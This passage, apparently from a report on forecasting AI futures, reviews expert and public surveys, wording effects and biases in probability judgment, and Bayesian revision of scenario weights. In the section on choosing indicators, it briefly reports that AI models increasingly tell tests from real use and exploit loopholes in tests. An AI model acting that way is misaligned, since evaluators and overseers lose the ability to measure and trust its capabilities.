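AI also came close to one of the experts' forecasts while the survey was still open. FRI asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 18 minutes short of that forecast with more than seven months of the year left. The median expert expected 8 hours by 2030. If the figure doubled every seven months, it would reach that in early 2027, so the experts were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown. They may be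 right, but a planner should ask whether they had a reason to expect a slowdown.

### Economists' weights and growth forecasts

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would affect the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only a small share of the 4,866 experts contacted took part, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region.

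Like LEAP, they used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, defined by what AI can do. This time they asked for the probability that an expert panel would judge each scenario the best match, and checked that the three probabilities added up to 100 per cent. They then asked for economic forecasts overall and under each scenario. The table gives the average weights and the median forecasts of annual economic growth.

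| | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6 per cent | 45.0 per cent | 40.8 per cent |
| Moderate | 47.4 per cent | 42.4 per cent | 41.0 per cent |
| Rapid | 14.0 per cent | 12.6 per cent | 18.1 per cent |
| Growth 2025–2029, overall | 2.5 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| Growth 2025–2029, if rapid | 3.3 per cent | 3.7 per cent | 3.5 per cent |
| Growth 2045–2049, overall | 2.5 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
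| Growth 2045–2049, if rapid | 3.5 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 4.5 per cent |

The AI specialists forecast higher long-run growth, 3.0 per cent overall and 5.3 per cent if progress is rapid. In the moderate scenario, growth falls between the overall and rapid figures. Because the three scenarios must average 2.5 per cent, the economists' answers then imply growth of at most about 2.1 per cent in the slow scenario in 2045–2049, if medians are treated as averages.

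HCAMag, a human resources trade publication, lists the forecasts for the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050. The share falls from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 59.2 per cent in the slow scenario, 57.0 per cent in the moderate and 55.0 per cent in the rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario to AI.

The slow scenario's average weight here was higher than its share of the votes in LEAP, but the change of wording may not be the reason, since the respondents and dates also differed. The question still had no option for stagnation. Individual answers varied widely, with the middle half of the AI specialists giving the slow scenario between about 17 and 60 per cent.

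The growth forecasts are more informative for a planner than the weights. Most economists would not expect a rapid economic transition even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist gave only a 10 per cent chance of growth above 7 per cent a year in 2045–2049. Multiplying that by the scenario's 14 per cent weight gives about a 1.4 per cent chance of both rapid AI progress and such growth. This is a crude estimate because economists who think rapid progress likely may also expect larger effects, and a burst of growth could begin and end before 2045. But a planner who used 14 per cent as the weight of a rapid economic transition would seriously misrepresent what the economists believe.

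Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expected different rates of progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, where the survey originated, and found that the two groups had very different expectations of what AI would be able to do. Of the staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of US adults. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, against 5 per cent of US workers. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

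The two results can both be true, because experts may disagree among themselves about economic effects while Anthropic's staff and the public disagree about capability. A planner should ask about capability and its effects separately, because an overall weight alone would not show which one respondents disagree about.

### Asking about parts of a scenario

Some researchers avoid asking people to weigh whole scenarios. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and specialists. They wrote four scenarios for 2030, based on how suddenly AI would advance and how far companies and countries would cooperate. One, "Pause Perdures", was a middle future in which policy brought a lasting halt to the largest training runs. The participants listed developments that would lead towards each scenario, ranked them,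 and wrote forecasting questions about roughly the top twenty and about related policies.

Questions of this kind are easier to check than a scenario. For instance, the participants gave a median chance of 51 or 68 per cent, depending on policy towards computer hardware, that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. But only five or six people answered each question on average, so one or two people changing their minds could have removed much of that difference. Metaculus itself rated the forecasts' resilience as low to moderate.

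Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, asked US adults what they expected of AI and used an economic model to work out which of three scenarios for 2030 fitted their answers. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth, while in the extreme one growth reaches 15 per cent a year. The median respondent's answers fitted the middle scenario, in which GDP rises by 8 per cent by 2030 and employment in cognitive work falls by 4 per cent.

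Respondents in such a survey do not have to compare three long descriptions or guess how others will vote. But the model's assumptions determine which scenario an answer belongs to, and a median answer isn't a weight. To get weights, a planner would need each respondent's probabilities for a range of capabilities, which she could then run through the model.

### How wording moves the answers

The best-known example of a wording effect comes from surveys of AI researchers by the organisation AI Impacts. The 2023 survey asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when it would be possible to build machines that did any given occupation better and more cheaply than people (definitions from Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

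Sarma and colleagues explain this 69-year gap by reading the second question as about economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts asked when such machines could be built, whether or not anyone used them. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The later date for occupations is therefore hard to justify logically, and planners should not use the gap to estimate how long AI takes to spread.

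A newer edition of the survey has the same problem. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives median dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, 56 years apart. The survey team could not fully explain the gap. They collected the 1,580 usable responses in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. They also thought researchers at leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

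AI Impacts also varied whether people gave dates or probabilities. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and half gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. For the question about tasks, the median date given for a 50 per cent chance was 20 years away. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance was only 30 per cent within 20 years and 50 per cent within 40.

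Together, the two effects make a large difference to someone planning to the mid-2040s. The median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance within 20 years when asked about tasks, and 2 per cent when asked about occupations. Adamczewski combines all the versions into one estimate: a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of the experts ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Combining the versions prevents anyone from quoting only the one they like, but a compromise between inconsistent answers may not reflect what any respondent believes.

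The format in which people answer can matter even more when the chance is small. Bouchard cites a 2023 FRI survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. The LEAP author replied that this is a special difficulty of measuring low probabilities. That may be so, but scenario sets often include low-probability outcomes, such as a collapse.

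### A corrected question

Bouchard's first criticism suggests that a question should include an option in which AI hardly improves, and titotal's suggests that it should ask directly for probabilities. A planner could do both by using the fixed panel of 40 occupations from the definition of muddled stasis. Testers would compare the best AI systems of 2035 with those of 2026, giving both the same tools and computing time. The newer systems would count as clearly better in an occupation if graders preferred their work on at least 60 per cent of the tasks. All the limits in the question are only suggestions.

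She would then ask: "What is the probability that each of these will be true on 31 December 2035? Your answers must add up to 100 per cent."

| Option | What the tests show |
|---|---|
| Stagnation | AI is clearly better than in 2026 in fewer than 4 of the 40 occupations |
| Patchy progress | AI is clearly better in 4 to 20 occupations |
| Broad progress | AI is clearly better in more than 20 occupations |
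| Near-complete capability | AI matches experienced professionals in more than 32 occupations, however much it has improved |
| Other | None of these, for example because a ban has taken the best systems off the market; please describe |

The first three options apply only if AI matches professionals in 32 occupations or fewer, so that no outcome fits two options. Respondents do not have to agree on how good AI is today, because the tests measure the change from a fixed date. If many people put weight on "other" and describe the same future, the planner knows which option to add.

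These options describe only capability, so she also needs to ask for the chance of a rapid transition, a collapse or neither by 2035 under each option. Suppose a respondent gives the five options 15, 35, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, in the order of the table, and puts the chance of a rapid transition under each at 2, 5, 20, 50 and 10 per cent. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives a rapid transition a weight of about 16 per cent. More than half of that comes from options other than near-complete capability, and a question about AGI alone would have missed it.

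If she wants to score the respondents later, she can also ask, as titotal suggests, which option a panel will most often choose in 2035, and with what probability. She should keep those answers separate from the weights.

A planner can test whether the wording affects the answers by giving a random half of the respondents a different version of the question. One version might list stagnation, patchy progress and broad progress separately, and the other might combine them in a single option, since experiments have shown that dividing a category can raise the total probability people assign to it. If the combined weight is 60 per cent in one version and 80 per cent in the other, she should use that range instead of a single figure.

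## Whether forecasts give dramatic outcomes too much weight

Critics of AI forecasting often claim that people give takeoffs and catastrophes more weight than they deserve. If so, planners should lower those weights before using them. Psychological experiments can show whether vivid descriptions raise people's estimates, but most of these experiments concern politics, medicine or causes of death, so they apply to technology only by analogy. Comparing old forecasts with what happened can show whether the estimates were too high, though few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates.

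### Adding a cause to an outcome

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known experiments in 1983. They studied the "conjunction fallacy", the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland.

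An invasion followed by a suspension of diplomatic relations cannot be more probable than a suspension alone, because relations could also break down without an invasion. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for both together and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. Students likewise gave 3.1 per cent to a Californian earthquake that caused a deadly flood, and 2.2 per cent to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. In these examples and a third about oil, estimates were 1.4 to 3.4 times as high when a cause was named. However, all the outcomes were rare, and an estimate of 40 per cent cannot triple, so planners should not apply these ratios to their own weights.

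Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios lead people to favour an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps over one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a takeoff story has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last. The whole story has a 33 per cent chance of happening. The other 67 per cent is spread across failures at different steps, and a reader can easily dismiss each failure because that step will probably succeed.

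People tend to judge a future more probable when it is described in detail, whether or not it is dramatic. A careful account of how courts and hospitals take thirty years to adopt AI would seem more probable than the bare phrase "slow diffusion". Dramatic futures benefit from this bias more often because people write about them in more detail. Middle futures tend to seem less probable by comparison, since a plateau can begin for many unrelated reasons and is therefore harder to describe in a single detailed story.

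Psychologists still disagree about what causes the conjunction effect. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* lists three kinds of explanation: people may judge by resemblance, misunderstand the wording, or use rules of thumb that work well in everyday life. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them gave contradictory answers. That matters less to a planner than the higher estimates, because her readers will often see one detailed story without a plain version beside it.

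Describing several routes to an outcome, with the probability of each, can instead make the outcome seem less likely. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* follows up this finding with six experiments. Some participants did not realise what the separate probabilities added up to, and a small group who gave very low answers accounted for at least part of the effect. An analyst might write that AI could stall because methods are exhausted (12 per cent), investors panic (8 per cent) or chips run short (5 per cent). If these causes do not overlap, the total is 25 per cent, but the analyst should print that total because a careless reader may remember something nearer 10.

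### Listing some outcomes and grouping the rest

People also give more probability to a category when a question lists its parts. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In one experiment, people estimated that natural causes accounted for 58 per cent of American deaths. Others estimated 18 per cent for cancer, 22 for heart attacks and 33 for other natural causes, a total of 73 per cent.

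Respondents might take the mention of cancer as a hint that it is common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit obviously gave no hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

Doctors make the same error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put the last at 50 per cent on average. The other half were also given three diagnoses, including appendicitis, that the first group had to count under "none of the above". They gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a combined 69 per cent, and gave gastroenteritis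 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the first group.

A planner who offers respondents "takeoff", "collapse" and "neither" puts every middle future under "neither". If the respondents behave like the doctors, they will give that option too little weight. But a list with five kinds of slow progress and one entry for "rapid transition" would have the reverse bias, because a rapid transition can also happen in several ways.

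Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 expert physicians about a heart patient. Each estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The average answers were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, a total of 164 per cent, and all four were higher than the frequencies in published research. When one group of students estimated the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay and another the probability that the patient would die during it, they gave 78 and 21 per cent, a total of almost 100. People therefore inflate the probability of an outcome when they compare it with several unspecified alternatives, but largely avoid this when they answer a yes-or-no question.

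Using words instead of numbers does not stop people from giving a set of possible outcomes too much total probability. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, respondents judged how likely different diagnoses were in three medical cases, using words, numbers or both. The combined probabilities were too high on every scale, and longer lists of diagnoses made them higher.

In the experiment closest to technology, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with some branches removed. People should have moved the probability of the missing faults to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Since a car is a familiar machine with known faults, people may leave out even more when they judge an unfinished technology.

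Listing examples can also lower an estimate. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors' (2009)* discusses an experiment in which people thought death from disease less likely when the question described it as death from pneumonia or another disease. Naming an unlikely example apparently made the whole category seem less likely. A planner who illustrates a plateau with a solar storm that destroys the world's data centres could likewise lead people to underestimate the chance of a plateau.

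The same paper mentions the "ignorance prior", the idea that people start by giving every listed option the same probability. In a set with takeoff, extinction, abundance and slow change, slow change starts at 25 per cent. If the planner divides it into slow diffusion and a plateau, the two together start at 40 per cent, although she has learned nothing about the future.

Open-minded experts also inflate the probabilities of futures they imagine, and may do so more than others. In *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts imagined many possible futures for Canada or Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 per cent. "Foxes", who draw on many different ideas, were more susceptible than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were usually the better forecasters,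 but they found it easier to take each new scenario seriously.

### Random error and rare events

In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often Americans die from various causes. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also gave higher estimates for some causes than for others that were just as common, partly because those causes were more memorable or received more media coverage. An AI takeover is memorable and widely covered, so forecasters may give it too much weight for the same reason.

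However, random mistakes alone could produce the first of these biases. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes that people estimate a probability by recalling examples and sometimes misreading them. If *p* is the true probability and *d* is the chance of misreading an example, the average estimate is

(1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*.

If people misread one example in ten, they will estimate a true probability of 5 per cent at 14 per cent on average, and a true probability of 80 per cent at 74. The model also explains why estimates for two exclusive outcomes add up correctly while those for longer lists do not. If *n* exclusive outcomes cover every possibility and people misread a share *d* of examples, their estimates total 1 + (*n* − 2)*d* on average. With one example in ten misread, that is 100 per cent for two outcomes and 120 per cent for four.

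This model does not justify lowering the weights of dramatic outcomes in general. Random error makes people overestimate the probability of a rapid transition if it is really 5 per cent, but underestimate it if it is really 80 per cent. A critic who says that forecasters overestimate the probability of rapid transitions because people overestimate the probability of rare events is assuming that rapid transitions are rare.

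### What became of earlier forecasts

The standard example of expecting too much is Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred "very likely" innovations, about 45 per cent of which a panel judged accurate. In Richard Albright's 2002 analysis of the panel's answers, about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. The correct forecasts included two-way pocket phones, and the wrong ones included artificial moons to light large areas at night.

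Halving all hundred probabilities would have improved most of the forecasts but made those closest to AI worse. The result also concerns inventions, not their consequences. Someone can correctly predict pocket phones but misjudge how much they will change society.

The 2002 essay *Great Transition* described six possible worlds in three groups: two "Conventional Worlds", two worlds of social collapse or authoritarian rule, and two of deep change towards sustainability. Twenty years later, the essay's publishers asked contributors which future had arrived. Hammond (2022) answered in *High-Tech and High-Risk* that the world was "largely stuck in Conventional Worlds", with growing signs of breakdown and of a "Fortress World", in which elites protect themselves from everyone else.

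The least dramatic group of scenarios came closest, but neither of its two stories fit. One relied on open markets, which Hammond thought rivalry between the United States and China was dividing. The other relied on reforming governments, which he found weak or improbable. A planner who had put all her weight for undramatic futures on either story would have chosen the right group but been wrong about the details. Hammond was giving only his own opinion, and he had helped write the original essay. The scenarios also had no probabilities to score.

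Self-driving cars have succeeded slowly and only in part. In the mid-2010s, several company leaders expected cars to drive themselves almost anywhere within about five years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the following year, but this did not happen. Waymo, Google's sister company, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in parts of a few American cities.

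In 2016, it would have been right to expect driverless taxis in at least one city by 2021, but badly wrong to expect them to replace most drivers by then. Forecasters overestimated how fast the cars would spread, and sceptics who thought they would never work without a driver were also wrong. This is only one well-known case, and smartphones, which spread within a few years, would suggest that forecasts of rapid change are sometimes right.

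*AI 2027* shows how readers can misunderstand even the date of a dramatic forecast. Its writers published it in April 2025 and added a note in November explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance before 2027, then 15 per cent in 2027, 13 in 2028, 12 in 2029, 10 in 2030 and less in each later year. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median falls in 2030 and there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI comes after 2027 or never.

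The writers compared the story with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, then at about 75 per cent in a later review. In the story, companies deploy "superhuman coders", AI systems better than their best engineers, by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 75 per cent of the predicted pace, this would take about 31 months, until November 2027, and at 65 per cent, until March 2028. These dates assume a steady pace, but in the story AI speeds up its own development, so the delay could grow or shrink.

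FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had by January 2026 pushed back their median dates for superhuman coders to late 2029 and early 2032. In April, both brought their forecasts forward by about a year and a half, partly because METR's measure of the tasks AI can complete was growing faster than they had expected. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed a more cautious estimate to *AI 2027*, moved its own date from 2032 to 2031.

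FutureSearch also lists events that resemble the story in *AI 2027*, though it admits that a story is hard to score. Some of the matches are loose. For example, FutureSearch compares the sidelining or firing of individual "AI safety sympathizers" in the story with the US government's attempt to blacklist Anthropic as a whole. A fair score would need a list of predictions drawn up beforehand, and would have to count dull and failed ones too. So far, events have moved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, but have come closer to it than many sceptics expected. Its endings, which include human extinction, remain untested.

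### Forecasts that expected too little

People can also give too much weight to present conditions. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named "status quo bias" in 1988 after finding that people tend to keep an option they already have. Their experiments tested choices, such as how to invest an inheritance, and did not show that people predict too little change. Applying the term to forecasts, as people often do, goes beyond the original evidence.

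Collins reports more direct evidence from Tetlock's work in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, which compares how far experts changed their minds after a surprise with how far their own earlier estimates implied they should. Foxes moved about 59 per cent of that distance and hedgehogs 19 per cent. If those estimates implied raising a probability from 20 to 40 per cent, a typical fox would have stopped at about 32 per cent and a typical hedgehog at about 24. But slow updating preserves any existing belief, including a belief that a takeoff is near.

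Familiarity may also favor either dramatic or undramatic futures, depending on the organization. *Polyscene* (2026), which presents software for generating scenarios, argues that scenario workshops concentrate on the futures that feel most familiar and tie each story to the first assumption people hear. The familiar future is probably a continuation of the present in most government departments, but it may be a rapid transition in an AI company.

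Forecasts of AI test scores are better evidence that forecasters expect too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey of its expert panel in late 2025. The panel forecast what percentage of the problems the best AI system would solve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent.

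A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the frontier had advanced less than the individual scores suggested. Luck may also have contributed to GPT-5.2's score. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve at least five of 15 problems about 5 per cent of the time, and researchers who tried several such models and reported the best would get that result more often.

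Still, the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other AI tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Four tests are too few to establish a general rule, and many people chose them because they expected AI to improve on them. But they are strong enough evidence against the idea that AI forecasters always expect too much progress.

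People may both underestimate AI's technical progress and overestimate its social effects. The early test results are a reason to expect capable AI sooner, but they do not show how fast hospitals will adopt it.

### "Nothing ever happens"

People who bet on prediction markets have a half-serious rule that "nothing ever happens", so they should bet on "no". The record seems to support it. On the large public forecasting platforms, very roughly two-thirds of yes-or-no questions resolve "no", though the share varies with the platform and period.

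Even on these figures, the rule does poorly as a forecast. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the average squared error, where lower is better. If a third of questions resolve "yes", always giving a probability of zero scores 0.33, always giving 50 per cent scores 0.25, and always giving 33 per cent scores 0.22.

The share of "no" answers also depends on how people word the questions. Suppose a government is certain to fall this year, and a platform asks every month whether it will fall that month. Eleven questions resolve "no" and one resolves "yes", so always answering "no" is right 92 per cent of the time, even though the government falls. If the platform had asked each month whether the government would survive, always answering "no" would be right 8 per cent of the time.

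Question writers also choose subjects that have attracted attention. A platform may ask about a threatened coup because newspapers are discussing it, and most threatened coups never happen. But writers can't ask about disasters they haven't imagined. The share of "no" answers therefore depends on which questions people thought to ask, and it could rise or fall even if the world kept changing at the same rate.

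Judging forecasts over short periods can also hide how likely a dramatic outcome is over a long one. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each month, betting against it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, yet the chance that it happens between now and 2045 is about 90 per cent. Small chances accumulate across separate events in the same way. If ten independent upheavals each have a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent.

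A better test would follow a fixed list of subjects for many years. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts of rare events, including the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster over time where expertise gave no advantage. Expecting no change is thus a sensible starting point for rare events, but subject knowledge can sometimes improve on it.

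### Studying a danger because the stakes are high

Some attention to extreme outcomes is justified even if they are unlikely. A hospital practises for a fire without expecting one this year. Like Sarma and colleagues, *AI 2027* points to military planning for a conflict over Taiwan, and it adds that writing out a whole future exposes questions that had been missed. A planner can accept these reasons for studying an extreme future and still give it a weight of 2 per cent.

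The argument justifies study and preparation, but it is not evidence about likelihood. Studying a danger may also make it seem more likely. The experiments on added causes suggest that a team that spends six months writing detailed takeoff scenarios will raise its estimate of a takeoff's likelihood even if it finds no new evidence. Its readers may also forget why it chose the subject, much as many people came to treat the high-emissions climate pathway RCP8.5 as "business as usual". A planner can reduce these risks by collecting weights before anyone reads the scenarios and printing each scenario's weight at the top.

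Mentioning a serious possibility can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with lupus, a fever and a headache, and asked whether they would order a brain scan. The share who said yes was 20 per cent when the description listed only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32 per cent when it also listed several more serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull.

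The experiment does not show which group made the better decision. If the scan was cheap and safe, the longer list may have helped by reminding students of something they should have considered. The planner can likewise buy a cheap precaution in response to a frightening scenario. She should then check whether she is buying it because the possible loss is large or because she now thinks the loss is more likely. If she thinks it is more likely, she should check whether she has any evidence for that.

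### Correcting the weights

The evidence does not support a fixed discount for dramatic outcomes, but it suggests ways to find and reduce particular errors.

Asking about numbers of cases helps people avoid the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked students with little knowledge of statistics what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65 per cent of the students gave the narrower group the higher figure. That share fell to 25 per cent when students were asked how many men out of 100 fit each description, and to 11 per cent when they first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A planner can ask: "Imagine 100 possible versions of the next twenty years. In how many does AI stall? In how many of those does an investor panic cause it?" This makes it hard to give a specific story more weight than the broader outcome that includes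 it.

She should also describe all the main outcomes in equal detail. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail and to break up broad categories. For AI, she could list four causes each for a rapid transition, a middle future and a collapse. If she doubts that the lists are equally good, she can randomly split her respondents and give each half a different version.

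If people estimate the probability of each scenario separately, rescaling their answers to add up to 100 per cent may still give unlikely scenarios too much weight. The table shows an invented case in which the random-error model of *Surprisingly Rational* holds and people misread one example in ten.

| Scenario | True weight | Average estimate | Rescaled to 100 per cent | Corrected for random error |
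|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | 60 per cent | 58 per cent | 48 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Capability plateau | 25 per cent | 30 per cent | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Rapid transition | 10 per cent | 18 per cent | 15 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Collapse | 5 per cent | 14 per cent | 12 per cent | 5 per cent |

The planner can make the correction without knowing the true weights. Her estimates add up to 120 per cent. Since the total should be 1 + (*n* − 2)*d* and there are four scenarios, *d* is 0.2 / 2, or 10 per cent. She subtracts 10 percentage points from each estimate and divides each result by 0.8. Simply rescaling the estimates to total 100 per cent would have left collapse at more than twice its true weight.

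This correction suits the average of many people's answers, not one person's, and works only if random error causes the excess. For example, estimates of 56, 42, 28 and 14 per cent imply that *d* is 20 per cent and that the last scenario has a probability of −10 per cent, which is impossible and shows that something else is wrong, such as two scenarios overlapping. The simplest safeguard is to start with a yes-or-no question, whether a rapid transition will happen by 2045, and then divide the remaining probability among the other scenarios.

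"Extremising", or moving combined forecasts closer to 0 or 100 per cent, is another popular correction that can easily go wrong here. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes the Good Judgment Project, which won a US government forecasting tournament partly by using it. The reasoning is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence, so their average is too cautious. One common formula squares the odds, which turns 20 per cent into 6 and 80 per cent into 94. The tournament's questions covered political and economic events whose outcomes would soon be known. Nobody has shown that extremising improves scenario weights for 2045, and it would shrink any scenario given less than 50 per cent, dramatic or not, without new evidence.

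The planner can guard against expecting too little by converting each forecast into a rate of change and comparing it with the recent record. She can also score forecasts of what AI can do separately from forecasts of how widely people use it, because the errors may run in opposite directions. Suppose past forecasts put capabilities two years too late and widespread use three years too early. Correcting both would widen the expected gap between them by five years, so she would give more weight to slow diffusion and less to both a plateau and a rapid transition. The AI tests and the self-driving cars suggest errors in these directions, but there are too few cases to estimate the size of the corrections.

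## How to track which future is arriving and revise the weights

Even carefully corrected weights go out of date. A planner who decides what a surprising result means only after seeing it will tend to find that it confirms what she already believed. She can guard against this by choosing indicators in advance and writing down how probable each result would be in each scenario.

### Choosing indicators in advance

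An indicator is useful only if its result is more probable in one scenario than in another. Companies would release better AI products every year under either a capability plateau or steady progress, so a year full of product launches hardly changes the weights. If the planner gives such a year a probability of 90 per cent under a plateau and 95 per cent under steady progress, the launches multiply the odds of steady progress by only 1.06. A year in which the best systems make their usual gains on hard new tasks might have probabilities of 5 and 80 per cent, which would multiply the odds by 16.

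The indicator should also be hard to game. Sarma and colleagues warn that test questions leak into training data and that leading AI tests often saturate within two years, meaning the best systems score too high for the test to rank them. Bengio and colleagues add that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Keeping questions private and using testers from outside the AI companies both help. Opinions are the easiest measure to inflate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

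Frequent publication matters because a yearly survey gives someone planning to 2030 only three or four readings. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI came in the late 2020s. They also prefer several imperfect signals to one definitive measure.

Snyder (2026) observes in *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030*, an article for business leaders, that recent signals about AI often point in very different directions. Some of this conflict disappears when planners separate what AI can do, how widely people use it and how it affects the economy. The table shows roughly what to expect of each measure in four futures.

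| Future | Capability | Use | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau | Flat | May keep rising for years | Modest |
| Slow diffusion | Rising | Rising slowly | Small outside a few sectors |
| Stop-and-go regulation | Rising, with interruptions | Falls after a ban and jumps when it ends | Uneven |
| Rapid transition | Rising, perhaps ever faster | Rising fast | Large within years |

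No single measure separates all four futures, so she needs at least one indicator of each kind.

### Working a revision

The planner uses Bayes' rule to revise the weights when a result comes in. They multiply each scenario's old weight by the probability of the result in that scenario, then divide each product by the sum of the products.

Suppose she uses the four OECD classes for AI progress to 2030 and learns that capabilities have grown on trend for a year. All inputs in this example are illustrative.

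| Class | Old weight | Probability of an on-trend year | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 20 per cent | 5 per cent | 1.0 | 2 per cent |
| Progress slows | 30 per cent | 25 per cent | 7.5 | 17 per cent |
| Progress continues | 35 per cent | 80 per cent | 28.0 | 64 per cent |
| Progress accelerates | 15 per cent | 50 per cent | 7.5 | 17 per cent |

The products add up to 44, so the new weight of "continues" is 28/44, or 64 per cent. An on-trend year is only 50 per cent likely under acceleration because gains would often exceed the trend.

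The 5 per cent chance of an on-trend year under a stall applies only if the stall has already begun. That is true of the OECD class, but a planner may also count stalls that start later, and capabilities would grow normally until then. If half of her 20 per cent represents stalls that begin after this year, the probability of an on-trend year under "stalls" is halfway between 5 and 80 per cent, or 42.5 per cent. An on-trend year then lowers the weight of a stall from 20 per cent to about 17, instead of to 2. Such a year is strong evidence against a stall that should be visible by now, but only weak evidence against one that might start in 2028.

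Counting the same evidence repeatedly causes a different error. Three capability tests taken in the same year mostly measure the same progress. If the planner treated them as three independent results, each with the probabilities in the table, "continues" would rise to 88 per cent and "slows" would fall to 2. She should combine such tests into one result before applying the rule. Likewise, a major report and ten articles about it are one piece of evidence.

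She should also avoid probabilities of zero. A scenario that she has once multiplied by zero can never recover, whatever happens later.

### Reading a flat stretch

If a capability measure stops rising for six months, AI may have reached a plateau, companies may have paused training or held back a release, or the test may be unable to measure further improvement.

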